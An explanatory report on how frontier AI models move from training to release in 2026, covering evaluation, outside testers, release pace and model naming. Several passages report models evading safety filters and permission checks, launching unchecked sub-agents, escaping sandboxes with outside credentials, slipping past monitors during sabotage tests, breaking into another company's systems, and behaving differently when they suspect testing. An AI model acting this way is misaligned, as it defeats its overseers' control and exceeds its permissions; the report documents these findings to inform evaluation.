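# Frontier AI model releases: their pace, the gap between announcement and deployment, and assessment before release

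## How a frontier model gets from training to the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. In late 2026 the best known are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all made by American companies. Each company trains a model, has its own staff use it in their work, tests it, and then releases it to customers by subscription or through a programming interface (API) that lets other firms build the model into their own software.

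The textbook order is base training, post-training, internal deployment, safety testing, announcement, limited access, general availability and later updates. In practice, these stages overlap, and developers sometimes return to an earlier one. Because the model keeps changing throughout, judging whether a developer assessed it properly requires knowing at which stage each test took place.

### Training and checkpoints

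In base training, or pretraining, the developer trains a large neural network on enormous amounts of data until it predicts that data well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists their training data as material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. A base model can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer uses further rounds of examples, grading and practice tasks to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests.

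During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. Developers also make variants that customers never see. Anthropic, for instance, keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do without them. Unless the card notes otherwise, Anthropic's published results come from the final checkpoints.

These steps can happen quickly. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic released them on 1 September. Anthropic therefore had at most three months to do any training on the newest data, test the finished model and write a card of more than 200 pages.

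Training can also pause and resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the summer when the company prepared GPT-6 Astra, its flagship (the model a developer presents as its most capable). Agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened isolation and monitoring. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It released Astra to customers on 3 September, when work on those later versions was already under way.

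### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, define the term more narrowly, as availability "exclusively for the developing organization". They also explain why they expect companies to use their most advanced models in-house first. They argue that researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do part of their work helps the company build the next model, and the company furthest ahead gains most.

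That was partly a forecast in April 2025, but by November 2026 Anthropic was advertising the practice. It said a team of agents running an earlier version of Claude Fable 5.2 had moved a critical production service from one programming language to another, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Some developers now test models before internal use begins as well as after. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which can prevent the company's own staff from using a model. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, more rarely, launching sub-agents with those checks disabled. Anthropic says such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Monitors do not catch everything, and Astra sometimes got past OpenAI's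 internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

### What testers try to establish

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before general availability, the point at which any ordinary customer can use the model. It covers dangerous capability, misaligned behaviour and the strength of the safeguards, and testing these requires different versions of the model.

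Testers relax or remove a model's safeguards to measure the upper limit of its dangerous capabilities, then compare the result with a threshold that the developer has set. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level, Critical, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws were in Astra's training data, since a model can do well on a familiar test partly from memory. It therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and the results on this set carry more weight than the perfect score. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on it, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. After expert-led trials against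 a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

Biology is harder to score. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's card for those models, reproduces results from an exercise with expert teams. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought that without Mythos 5.2 the task could not be done in the 16 hours allowed; in the other, 14 of 16 thought so. Yet no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's second threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its verdict. The complaint is fair, and it applies whenever a company judges its own model against its own threshold.

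Testers look for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful or unauthorised actions that nobody asked for, by giving models opportunities to misbehave. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up decoy targets around very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of them solvable only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

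This steep fall is an improvement, but some of it may come from a model recognising that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks that developers use to prevent harmful use. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, leaving the filters and account checks to catch it. A test of all the safeguards together is informative for customers only if testers ran it on the final configuration, meaning the exact model, settings and safeguards that customers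 receive. Capability results often come from a different configuration. OpenAI notes that its published cyber scores for Astra reflect the access it gives approved defenders, not the default product.

### Who tests and who decides

Developers do most of the testing themselves, and Anthropic states as much in its card. An outside evaluator is a government institute or independent organisation that tests a model it did not build. Four names recur:

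- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body. It tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits inside the US Commerce Department and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- METR is a non-profit that studies how much models can do on their own, including AI research. It tested both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.
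- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Newer evaluators turn up as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design alongside METR.

Much of the assessment before release depends on developers' goodwill. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 in giving CAISI access to models before release. Meta was not among the five. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, but the agreements were voluntary and the centre had no permanent legal standing.

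The developer decides whether to launch a model. Anthropic gives outside evaluators several versions of a model, with and without training against harmful answers, and says their findings contribute to its risk judgements and its decision to release. Regulators mostly set duties and require the developer to show it has met them. Anthropic, for example, maintains a written compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models.

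### Announcement, access and updates

An announcement and a release can fall on the same day or weeks apart. In between, developers often limit access to chosen customers, testers or partners. Google previewed Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of cyber defenders on 28 October 2026 and opened it more widely on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Those 13 days gave Google time to collect feedback and strengthen the safeguards.

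Developers can also limit access to part of a model for the long term. OpenAI sold Astra widely but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic splits one model into two products, as described below.

Early testers may use a different version of a model from the one the public later gets. When GPT-6.2 came out in November, some early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks halfway. OpenAI said that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). This explanation suits OpenAI, but it is plausible. Outside safety evaluators who test an earlier checkpoint also miss any later changes to the model.

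The main public record of this process is the system card, the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually published at release. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, safeguards, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. Cards contain much that outsiders could not find out alone, including awkward findings. In this one, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a sandbox flaw during a partner's test and read files outside its environment. But the company still chooses the tests and interprets the results. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, and cites METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9.

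Not every model gets a full card. OpenAI documented GPT-5.2, a point release (a revision within a numbered generation), in its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), explaining that the safety approach was largely unchanged. Cards also change after publication, so citations should include the version's date. On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the Astra card's change log that it had corrected scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfigured test. It added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same day.

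### A key to the model names

OpenAI names its models with a generation number followed by a tier name. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, describes Astra as the tier for demanding professional work and Sol as the one for everyday use. The two tiers do not always move through the same numbers. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra, although there was a public GPT-6.1 Sol.

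Anthropic aims Opus at routine coding and office work, and Fable and Mythos at the hardest problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations must apply to use Mythos, because its safeguards in those fields are looser. When Fable's filters block a cyber or biology request, an Opus model answers instead.

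Google's current generation is Gemini 4. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* describes the tiers: Carbon is for the longest and hardest projects, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon, the newest, is between them.

| Developer | Family or tier | Newest release as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT, Astra tier | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
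| OpenAI | GPT, Sol tier | GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus | Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable and Claude Mythos | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |
| Google | Gemini | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November |

### The time left for outsiders

Suppose a full outside assessment takes four weeks and the developer releases a successor after six. An evaluator who receives the final configuration on release day finishes on day 28. That leaves 14 days to write up the findings, let the developer check them, publish, hear objections and correct mistakes before the successor arrives on day 42. If the writing and checking take ten days, the report appears on day 38, four days before the successor. If access also comes a week late, the report appears on day 45, three days after the successor.

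The sum is simple:

time left = days between releases − delay before access − length of the assessment

The figures above give 42 − 0 − 28 = 14. An evaluator can gain time by starting before release. Two weeks of early access would bring the finish forward to day 14, but the evaluator would be testing a pre-release checkpoint, and someone would have to show that the results still hold for the released model.

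Six weeks is a short but realistic interval between releases. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October 2026 and replaced it with Neon 48 days later. An outside report finished on day 28 could contain an error like the one in OpenAI's health scores. If the evaluator needed the same 19 days to correct it, the correction would come on day 47, five days after the successor's release.

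## Counting releases and measuring the pace

The release interval, the number of days between one release and the next, depends on what one counts. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI released a new model every 41, 57 or 64 days on average, by three reasonable ways of counting. Published counts differ for similar reasons, and the highest ones combine releases from many companies.

### What to count

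The count should include new flagships and most point releases that replace the flagship. GPT-6.2 Astra has 62 points on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and GPT-6 Astra has about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). A count that excluded GPT-6.2 Astra as a point release would miss this gain of about five points.

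It is harder to decide whether to count cheaper variants. They can raise a count quickly. Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim* noted that Google released three of its inexpensive Gemini Flash models within six weeks last summer. But a cheap model can also be strong. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the same index, matching the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Sol doesn't belong in a count of how fast the best models improve, but it does belong in a count of how often the public gets a capable model that needs checking.

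Names are a poor guide to which models are flagships. In July 2026, Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, above the cheaper Terra and Luna (News Anyway, *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate*, 2026). By September, Sol was the name of a cheaper tier below Astra. The developer's description of each model at launch is a safer guide. Models from the same family that come out on the same day should count as one release.

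Another approach counts models by how much they improve, regardless of their names. In May 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, made a timeline of only the models that scored at least three points above their predecessors on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026), he found that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up even by this measure. This rule excludes trivial updates, but the result depends on one firm's index, which the firm revises from time to time.

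### Which date to use

A release can have several dates. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners before releasing it to everyone on 9 July. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited number of organisations on 3 September and reached paying subscribers over the following days, as Standart reported in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

General availability is the better date for judging how long the public waits between models, while the announcement matters more for judging how much warning outsiders get. A count can use either date, as long as it uses the same one throughout. When a developer opens access over several days, as with Astra, the launch date is usually the only precise one on record, and the examples below use it.

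### A worked example: OpenAI

OpenAI released six models in 2026 that could pass as its flagship at the time:

| Model | Release date, 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |

The five intervals add up to 285 days, so the mean is 57. The median, the middle value when the intervals stand in order of size, is 56. There is a shortcut for the mean:

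mean interval = (last date − first date) ÷ (number of releases − 1)

The mean interval depends only on the first and last dates, so the choice of where to start and stop matters much more than the exact date of a release in between. For example, dating GPT-6 Astra five days later, to allow for its gradual opening, lengthens the interval before it by five days and shortens the interval after it by five, so the mean stays at 57 days.

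GPT-5.3-Codex may not belong in the count, because OpenAI built it for programming. Without it, the count starts on 5 March and the mean gap rises to 64 days. Keeping it and adding the cheaper Sol models that came out after Astra gives eight releases over the same 285 days, and the mean gap falls to 41 days. GPT-6 Sol arrived on 22 September, and OpenAI updated Sol to version 6.1 at its DevDay conference shortly afterwards, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't change the count because it came out on the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra.

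### The same exercise for Anthropic

Anthropic has two model lines that might count, Opus and Fable. The dates below for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 come from AI Stats, a site that plots benchmark scores by date. Those for the other Opus models come from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan.

| Model | Release date, 2026 | Days since the previous one |
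|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 48 |

A strict count of Anthropic's flagships should leave out Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, because Opus stopped being the company's top model when Fable 5 arrived in June. The strict count for OpenAI likewise leaves out the later Sol models. Anthropic then has six releases with a mean gap of 55 days, almost the same as OpenAI's 57. Including the two Opus models lowers Anthropic's mean to 40 days, which makes it look much faster than OpenAI.

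Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April for chosen partners only. By contrast, including it alongside all the Opus and Fable models lowers the mean to 35 days.

| Developer and rule | Releases | Mean interval (days) | Median interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flagships | 6 | 57 | 56 |
| OpenAI, without GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | 64 | 65.5 |
| OpenAI, with the later Sol models | 8 | 41 | 44–49 |
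| Anthropic, Opus and Fable | 8 | 40 | 42 |
| Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | 9 | 35 | 40.5 |
| Anthropic, top model only | 6 | 55 | 69 |

OpenAI's median interval with the Sol models included is a range because it depends on which day of DevDay week GPT-6.1 Sol was released. In Anthropic's strict count, Fable 5 followed Opus 4.8 after only 12 days. That one short interval pulls the mean well below the typical wait, which is a reason to report the median as well.

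### The pooling effect

Many headlines pool several developers into one stream of releases. Suppose seven developers each release a flagship every 49 days. Together they produce one a week on average. If only two of them had been in the business a few years earlier, also at 49 days each, the pooled interval would then have been about 24 days. It would have shrunk by more than two thirds without any company speeding up. In general:

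pooled interval = interval of each developer ÷ number of developers

When developers release at different paces, the average time between releases across all of them is the inverse of their combined releases per day. OpenAI's six flagships and Anthropic's eight Opus and Fable models together came out every 22 days on average, with a median gap of 19 days. The gaps include one of zero days in February, when both companies released a model on the same day, and one of 48 days in the autumn.

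Xinzhiyuan's headline figure of a new flagship every six days pools releases from 12 developers. Its article counted 14 flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic between 1 January and 22 September 2026, or one every 19 days, and at least 28 from ten Chinese developers, or one about every nine days. The Chinese developers averaged fewer than three flagships each over those 265 days, or one about every three months.

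### Reconciling the published counts

The most detailed count, in Segreto's newsletter essay *The Release Clock* (2026), covers 67 flagship text and reasoning models released by seven developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. It excludes image and video models and counts a family of models launched on the same day as one release. Sullivan (2026), in a Fast Company article that the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat carried in Arabic, compared the two halves of 2026 for only OpenAI and Anthropic. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted releases by five developers over the four quarters to June 2026. Its figures below are 365 days divided by the number of releases in those four quarters.

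| Count | Whose releases | Period | Average interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | Seven developers, pooled | 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 to July | 38, 29, 14, 8 |
| Segreto | Anthropic | 2024, 2025, 2026 to July | 116, 55, 29 |
| Segreto | OpenAI | 2024, 2025, 2026 to July | 103, 52, 35 |
| Sullivan | Anthropic | First half of 2026, second half to late September | 46, 26 |
| Sullivan | OpenAI | First half of 2026, second half to late September | 46, 51 |
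| SwiftAlerts | Anthropic | Year to June 2026 | 61 |
| SwiftAlerts | OpenAI | Year to June 2026 | 73 |

Segreto calls the pooled series "largely a composition effect", meaning that it reflects more companies releasing models. That is right about the level, since eight days is a figure for the whole industry and neither leading company releases models nearly that often. It is less convincing about the trend, because individual companies also sped up after 2024. Between 2024 and 2026 the pooled interval fell to a little over a quarter of its earlier length, Anthropic's to exactly a quarter, and OpenAI's to about a third. By Segreto's numbers, the two leaders accounted for roughly half of all releases at both ends of that period.

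Releases may not have sped up as much as Segreto's series suggests, because the measured pace also depends on which models are counted. The four OpenAI flagships from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol came 51 days apart on average, compared with 35 days in Segreto's series for roughly the same months, so Segreto must have counted models that the strict list leaves out. SwiftAlerts found intervals about twice as long as Segreto's for both companies. It covered an earlier period and aimed to exclude point releases, although it counted GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which most readers would call point releases.

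Both counts also missed Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Segreto and SwiftAlerts each wrote that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. AI Stats lists a version of Muse Spark with 58.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, ahead of Opus 4.7's 54.7%. Segreto found that Google's release intervals had widened in 2026, while SwiftAlerts saw a sprint in the second quarter. Readers should look for the list of models behind a published average before relying on it.

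Sullivan's figures cover too short a period to establish a trend. Sullivan's 51 days for OpenAI matches the average of the three intervals that ended on 9 July, 3 September and 22 September (77, 56 and 19 days), so Sullivan probably counted GPT-6 Sol and the smaller Luna as a flagship release. Without them, the average would be 66 days. For Anthropic, the eight models listed above give an average interval of 35 days between 9 June and 22 September, compared with Sullivan's 26, so Sullivan probably included at least one more model. The article also appeared just after a burst of releases. Anthropic's next flagship came 48 days after 22 September, and its average interval from June to November was 38 days, slightly shorter than the 41 days between February and June.

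Sullivan's more durable finding is that the time between entirely new flagships barely changed for either company during 2026. The strict lists support this to the extent that neither shows the pace increasing. OpenAI's two longest intervals came after April, and Anthropic's top model went 84 and then 69 days without a successor after Fable 5 appeared.

### How long a model stays the most capable

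Measuring how long each model keeps the top score for capability avoids the argument over what counts as a release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for roughly a year. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

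The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and July 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. This measure counts cheap variants and weak point releases only if they beat every other model. Because any company can end a model's lead, the median does not mean that the leading model's own developer replaces that model every seven weeks.

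Some changes of lead are too small to mean much. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be larger than that 4-point spread. Epoch AI's 90% confidence range for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, was about 151.5 to 158.4.

The top score has risen more steadily than models have been released. Epoch AI calculated that it has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate, a company that stays at the frontier and releases a model every 57 days gains about two points per release. If it released twice as often and the trend stayed the same, it would gain about one point per release. Tunguz, a venture investor, saw a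 similar pattern in the Artificial Analysis index, with large gains of three to five points about once a quarter and smaller gains in between.

### What explains the pace

There are at least four proposed explanations for the acceleration since 2024. All of them could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions, and the release record fits some better than others.

Developers now release more revisions of the same model, shipping improvements as they come instead of saving them for a large annual flagship. Further post-training can improve a model without a new round of base training. Epoch AI notes that faster progress roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that adjusts a model using graded attempts at tasks. One flagship can also yield several cheaper products. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna with methods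 similar to those behind Astra and offered them at much lower prices, according to Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*.

This explanation fits the record best. It explains why the total number of releases has risen while the time between wholly new flagship models has stayed flat, and why each release is a smaller step. It describes how companies release more often, but not why they want to.

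AI companies compete for customers who switch models quickly. Vercel, whose software routes developers' requests to different AI models, found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and that models have a "half-life" of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). Vercel's customers can change models with little effort, so they probably switch faster than most. But leaders of large companies told Axios in April that their IT teams were also avoiding long commitments to any one model (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026).

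The timing of GPT-6.2 Astra is also consistent with rivalry affecting the pace of releases. By early November, Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower price. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, with token prices 20% below its predecessor's. Eight days is far too short to build a model, so rivalry can at most have affected the launch date and price. Competition should also push every developer to release faster, but SwiftAlerts found sustained acceleration only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers may want to release faster but lack the means.

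OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public in 2027. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that AI companies time releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which analyses private companies, said that both firms must show investors that they can produce breakthroughs repeatedly. These are informed opinions about motive, without direct evidence from inside either company. The planned listings could have influenced particular launch dates this autumn, but they are a poor explanation for why release intervals halved between 2024 and 2025.

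The companies themselves emphasise AI-assisted research as a cause of the pace of releases. Anthropic says Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. At OpenAI, agents worked fewer hours than people until June. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day.

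Some outside evidence supports this. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years, and that greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

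These figures measure the speed of research, and faster research may not lead to more frequent releases. OpenAI's release dates are a rough test, and they show no sign yet that agents have shortened the time between models. Before June, while its agents still worked fewer hours than its people, OpenAI released flagship models 28 and 49 days apart. The next three intervals were 77, 56 and 75 days. The two-week training pause in August explains only part of the slowdown, since subtracting it from the 56-day interval still leaves 42 days. The test is weak because agents' help with research in August may only affect a model released months later.

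Mollick made the opposite inference in June, arguing that even limited self-improvement should make a company ship faster and that this was visible only at OpenAI and Anthropic. SwiftAlerts found the pattern in its own count but added that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Such help may well have contributed to the pace, but a release count cannot separate its effect from the effects of those other factors.

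The evidence most strongly suggests that companies have been releasing smaller improvements sooner since 2024, and competition gives them good reason to. AI-assisted research may also be making those improvements larger or easier to produce. If so, the effect will appear in measurements of capability before it appears in release dates.

### Why the trend does not lead to daily releases

On 22 September Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted a new model every day by early 2027. He was sharing a chart that, as Xinzhiyuan described it, showed the interval between releases from OpenAI and Anthropic combined falling from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. The two companies would have to release models 18 times as often to reach one a day within a few months. If he meant the whole industry, which Xinzhiyuan put at one release every six days, the pace would still have to increase sixfold.

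Segreto worked through slower versions of the same extrapolation. If the interval between releases across the seven developers keeps halving every year, it will fall from eight days to one around 2029. Anthropic alone would reach daily releases around 2031, and OpenAI around 2033. Google would do so in 2029 if it repeated its fastest year, but never if it continued on its 2026 trend. These dates vary so much with the choice of starting years that they have little value as forecasts.

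They also assume that the causes of the last few halvings will recur, but one of the main causes cannot. As Segreto points out, a company can switch from annual flagships to frequent smaller updates only once. To speed up further, it would need another change, such as much shorter training runs or largely automated research. More developers could still start releasing models, which would shorten the pooled interval but would not make any individual company faster.

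Automated research is the most plausible new source of acceleration, but Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already speeds up research and warns that forecasters, himself included, may be underestimating progress. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach "High" on the company's own scale for AI self-improvement, so the strength of that loop may change.

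Releases since Segreto's count ended have not followed the curve. OpenAI released its flagships an average of 51 days apart from February to July and 66 days apart from July to November. Including the autumn's Sol models lowers the second average to 33 days, but a fair comparison would then also have to include any cheaper models from the first half of the year.

Daily releases would also make the count meaningless. If the top score on Epoch's index kept rising by 14 points a year, each daily release would add about 0.04 points, far too little for any benchmark to detect. Customers would see a service that changed continuously, and the useful measure would be how much the system had changed since somebody last tested it.

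## Establishing which system a name and a score refer to

An assessor has to establish which system a developer tested before judging whether the developer tested it properly. The product name is rarely enough to identify the system. Developers change models without renaming them, sell one model under two names, and publish scores from set-ups that customers don't have.

### The parts of a name

| Part | Example | What it identifies |
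|---|---|---|
| Generation | GPT-6 | A numbered family of models |
| Point release | 6.1, 6.2 | A revision within the family |
| Tier | Astra, Sol, Luna | A size, price or intended use |
| Dated snapshot | gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | One fixed version of the model |
| Alias | chat-latest | Whichever version the developer currently points it to |
| Effort setting | low, medium, high, max | How much the model reasons before it answers |
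| Codename | im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot | A model that has no public name yet |

Tiers within a generation can differ in more than size and price. This autumn OpenAI let developers switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol but not in GPT-6.1 Sol, so a test of GPT-6 Sol with reasoning off can't be repeated on its successor. A higher number doesn't mean a stronger model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Fable 5.2 as the model to try when Opus 5.5 falls short. Some numbered models are never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

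Software can call GPT-5.5 through the API by either of two identifiers, gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a reference page for developers, the dated snapshot is for anyone who needs the model's behaviour to stay the same, but OpenAI does not promise this for the undated name.

Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used an undated identifier such as claude-sonnet-4-6 for a single fixed snapshot and given any updated version a new identifier. The older claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version, so a test log that gives only that name leaves some doubt about which snapshot was tested.

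Snapshots also expire. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a notice that API access to the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 will end on 10 December 2026, about 16 months after the model came out. After that date, outsiders will no longer be able to check an old GPT-5 result by rerunning the test through the API.

The effort setting is easy to overlook because most users never change it. Fable 5.1 defaults to high effort in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but to medium in the Claude.ai chat service, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Published scores often come from the highest effort settings. Each score in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is the best that the model reached at any effort setting.

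Before launch, a model may have only a codename. On LMArena, a public site, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site has let developers enter unreleased models under codenames. In May 2024 visitors tried one called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", and OpenAI then confirmed that it was a version of GPT-4o. Votes for an anonymous entry are evidence about a product only if the developer confirms that it later released the same version.

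### Why a number does not reveal a new base model

A developer can reuse an old base model for a new generation or train a new one for a point release. Outsiders can be sure whether the base model is new only when the developer explains what it did or when the base model is public.

Composer, a programming model from the software company Cursor, is one clear case of a name that doesn't identify the underlying model or the company that made it. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published for anyone to download, according to The Batch's *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. Cursor trained Kimi further on code and then used reinforcement learning in a copy of its own programming environment. For version 2.5, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and added written feedback on the model's mistakes.

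It is harder to tell whether Fable 5.1 is a fresh base model or the result of further training of Fable 5. Anthropic calls it a new large language model, which could mean either. Its knowledge cutoff is June 2026 and Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, so Anthropic must have trained 5.1 on at least some material too recent for Fable 5, but it could have done that without starting from scratch. The price per token is the same as Fable 5's, apart from a discount on text the model has already processed. That would fit a model of the same size, but companies set prices for many reasons.

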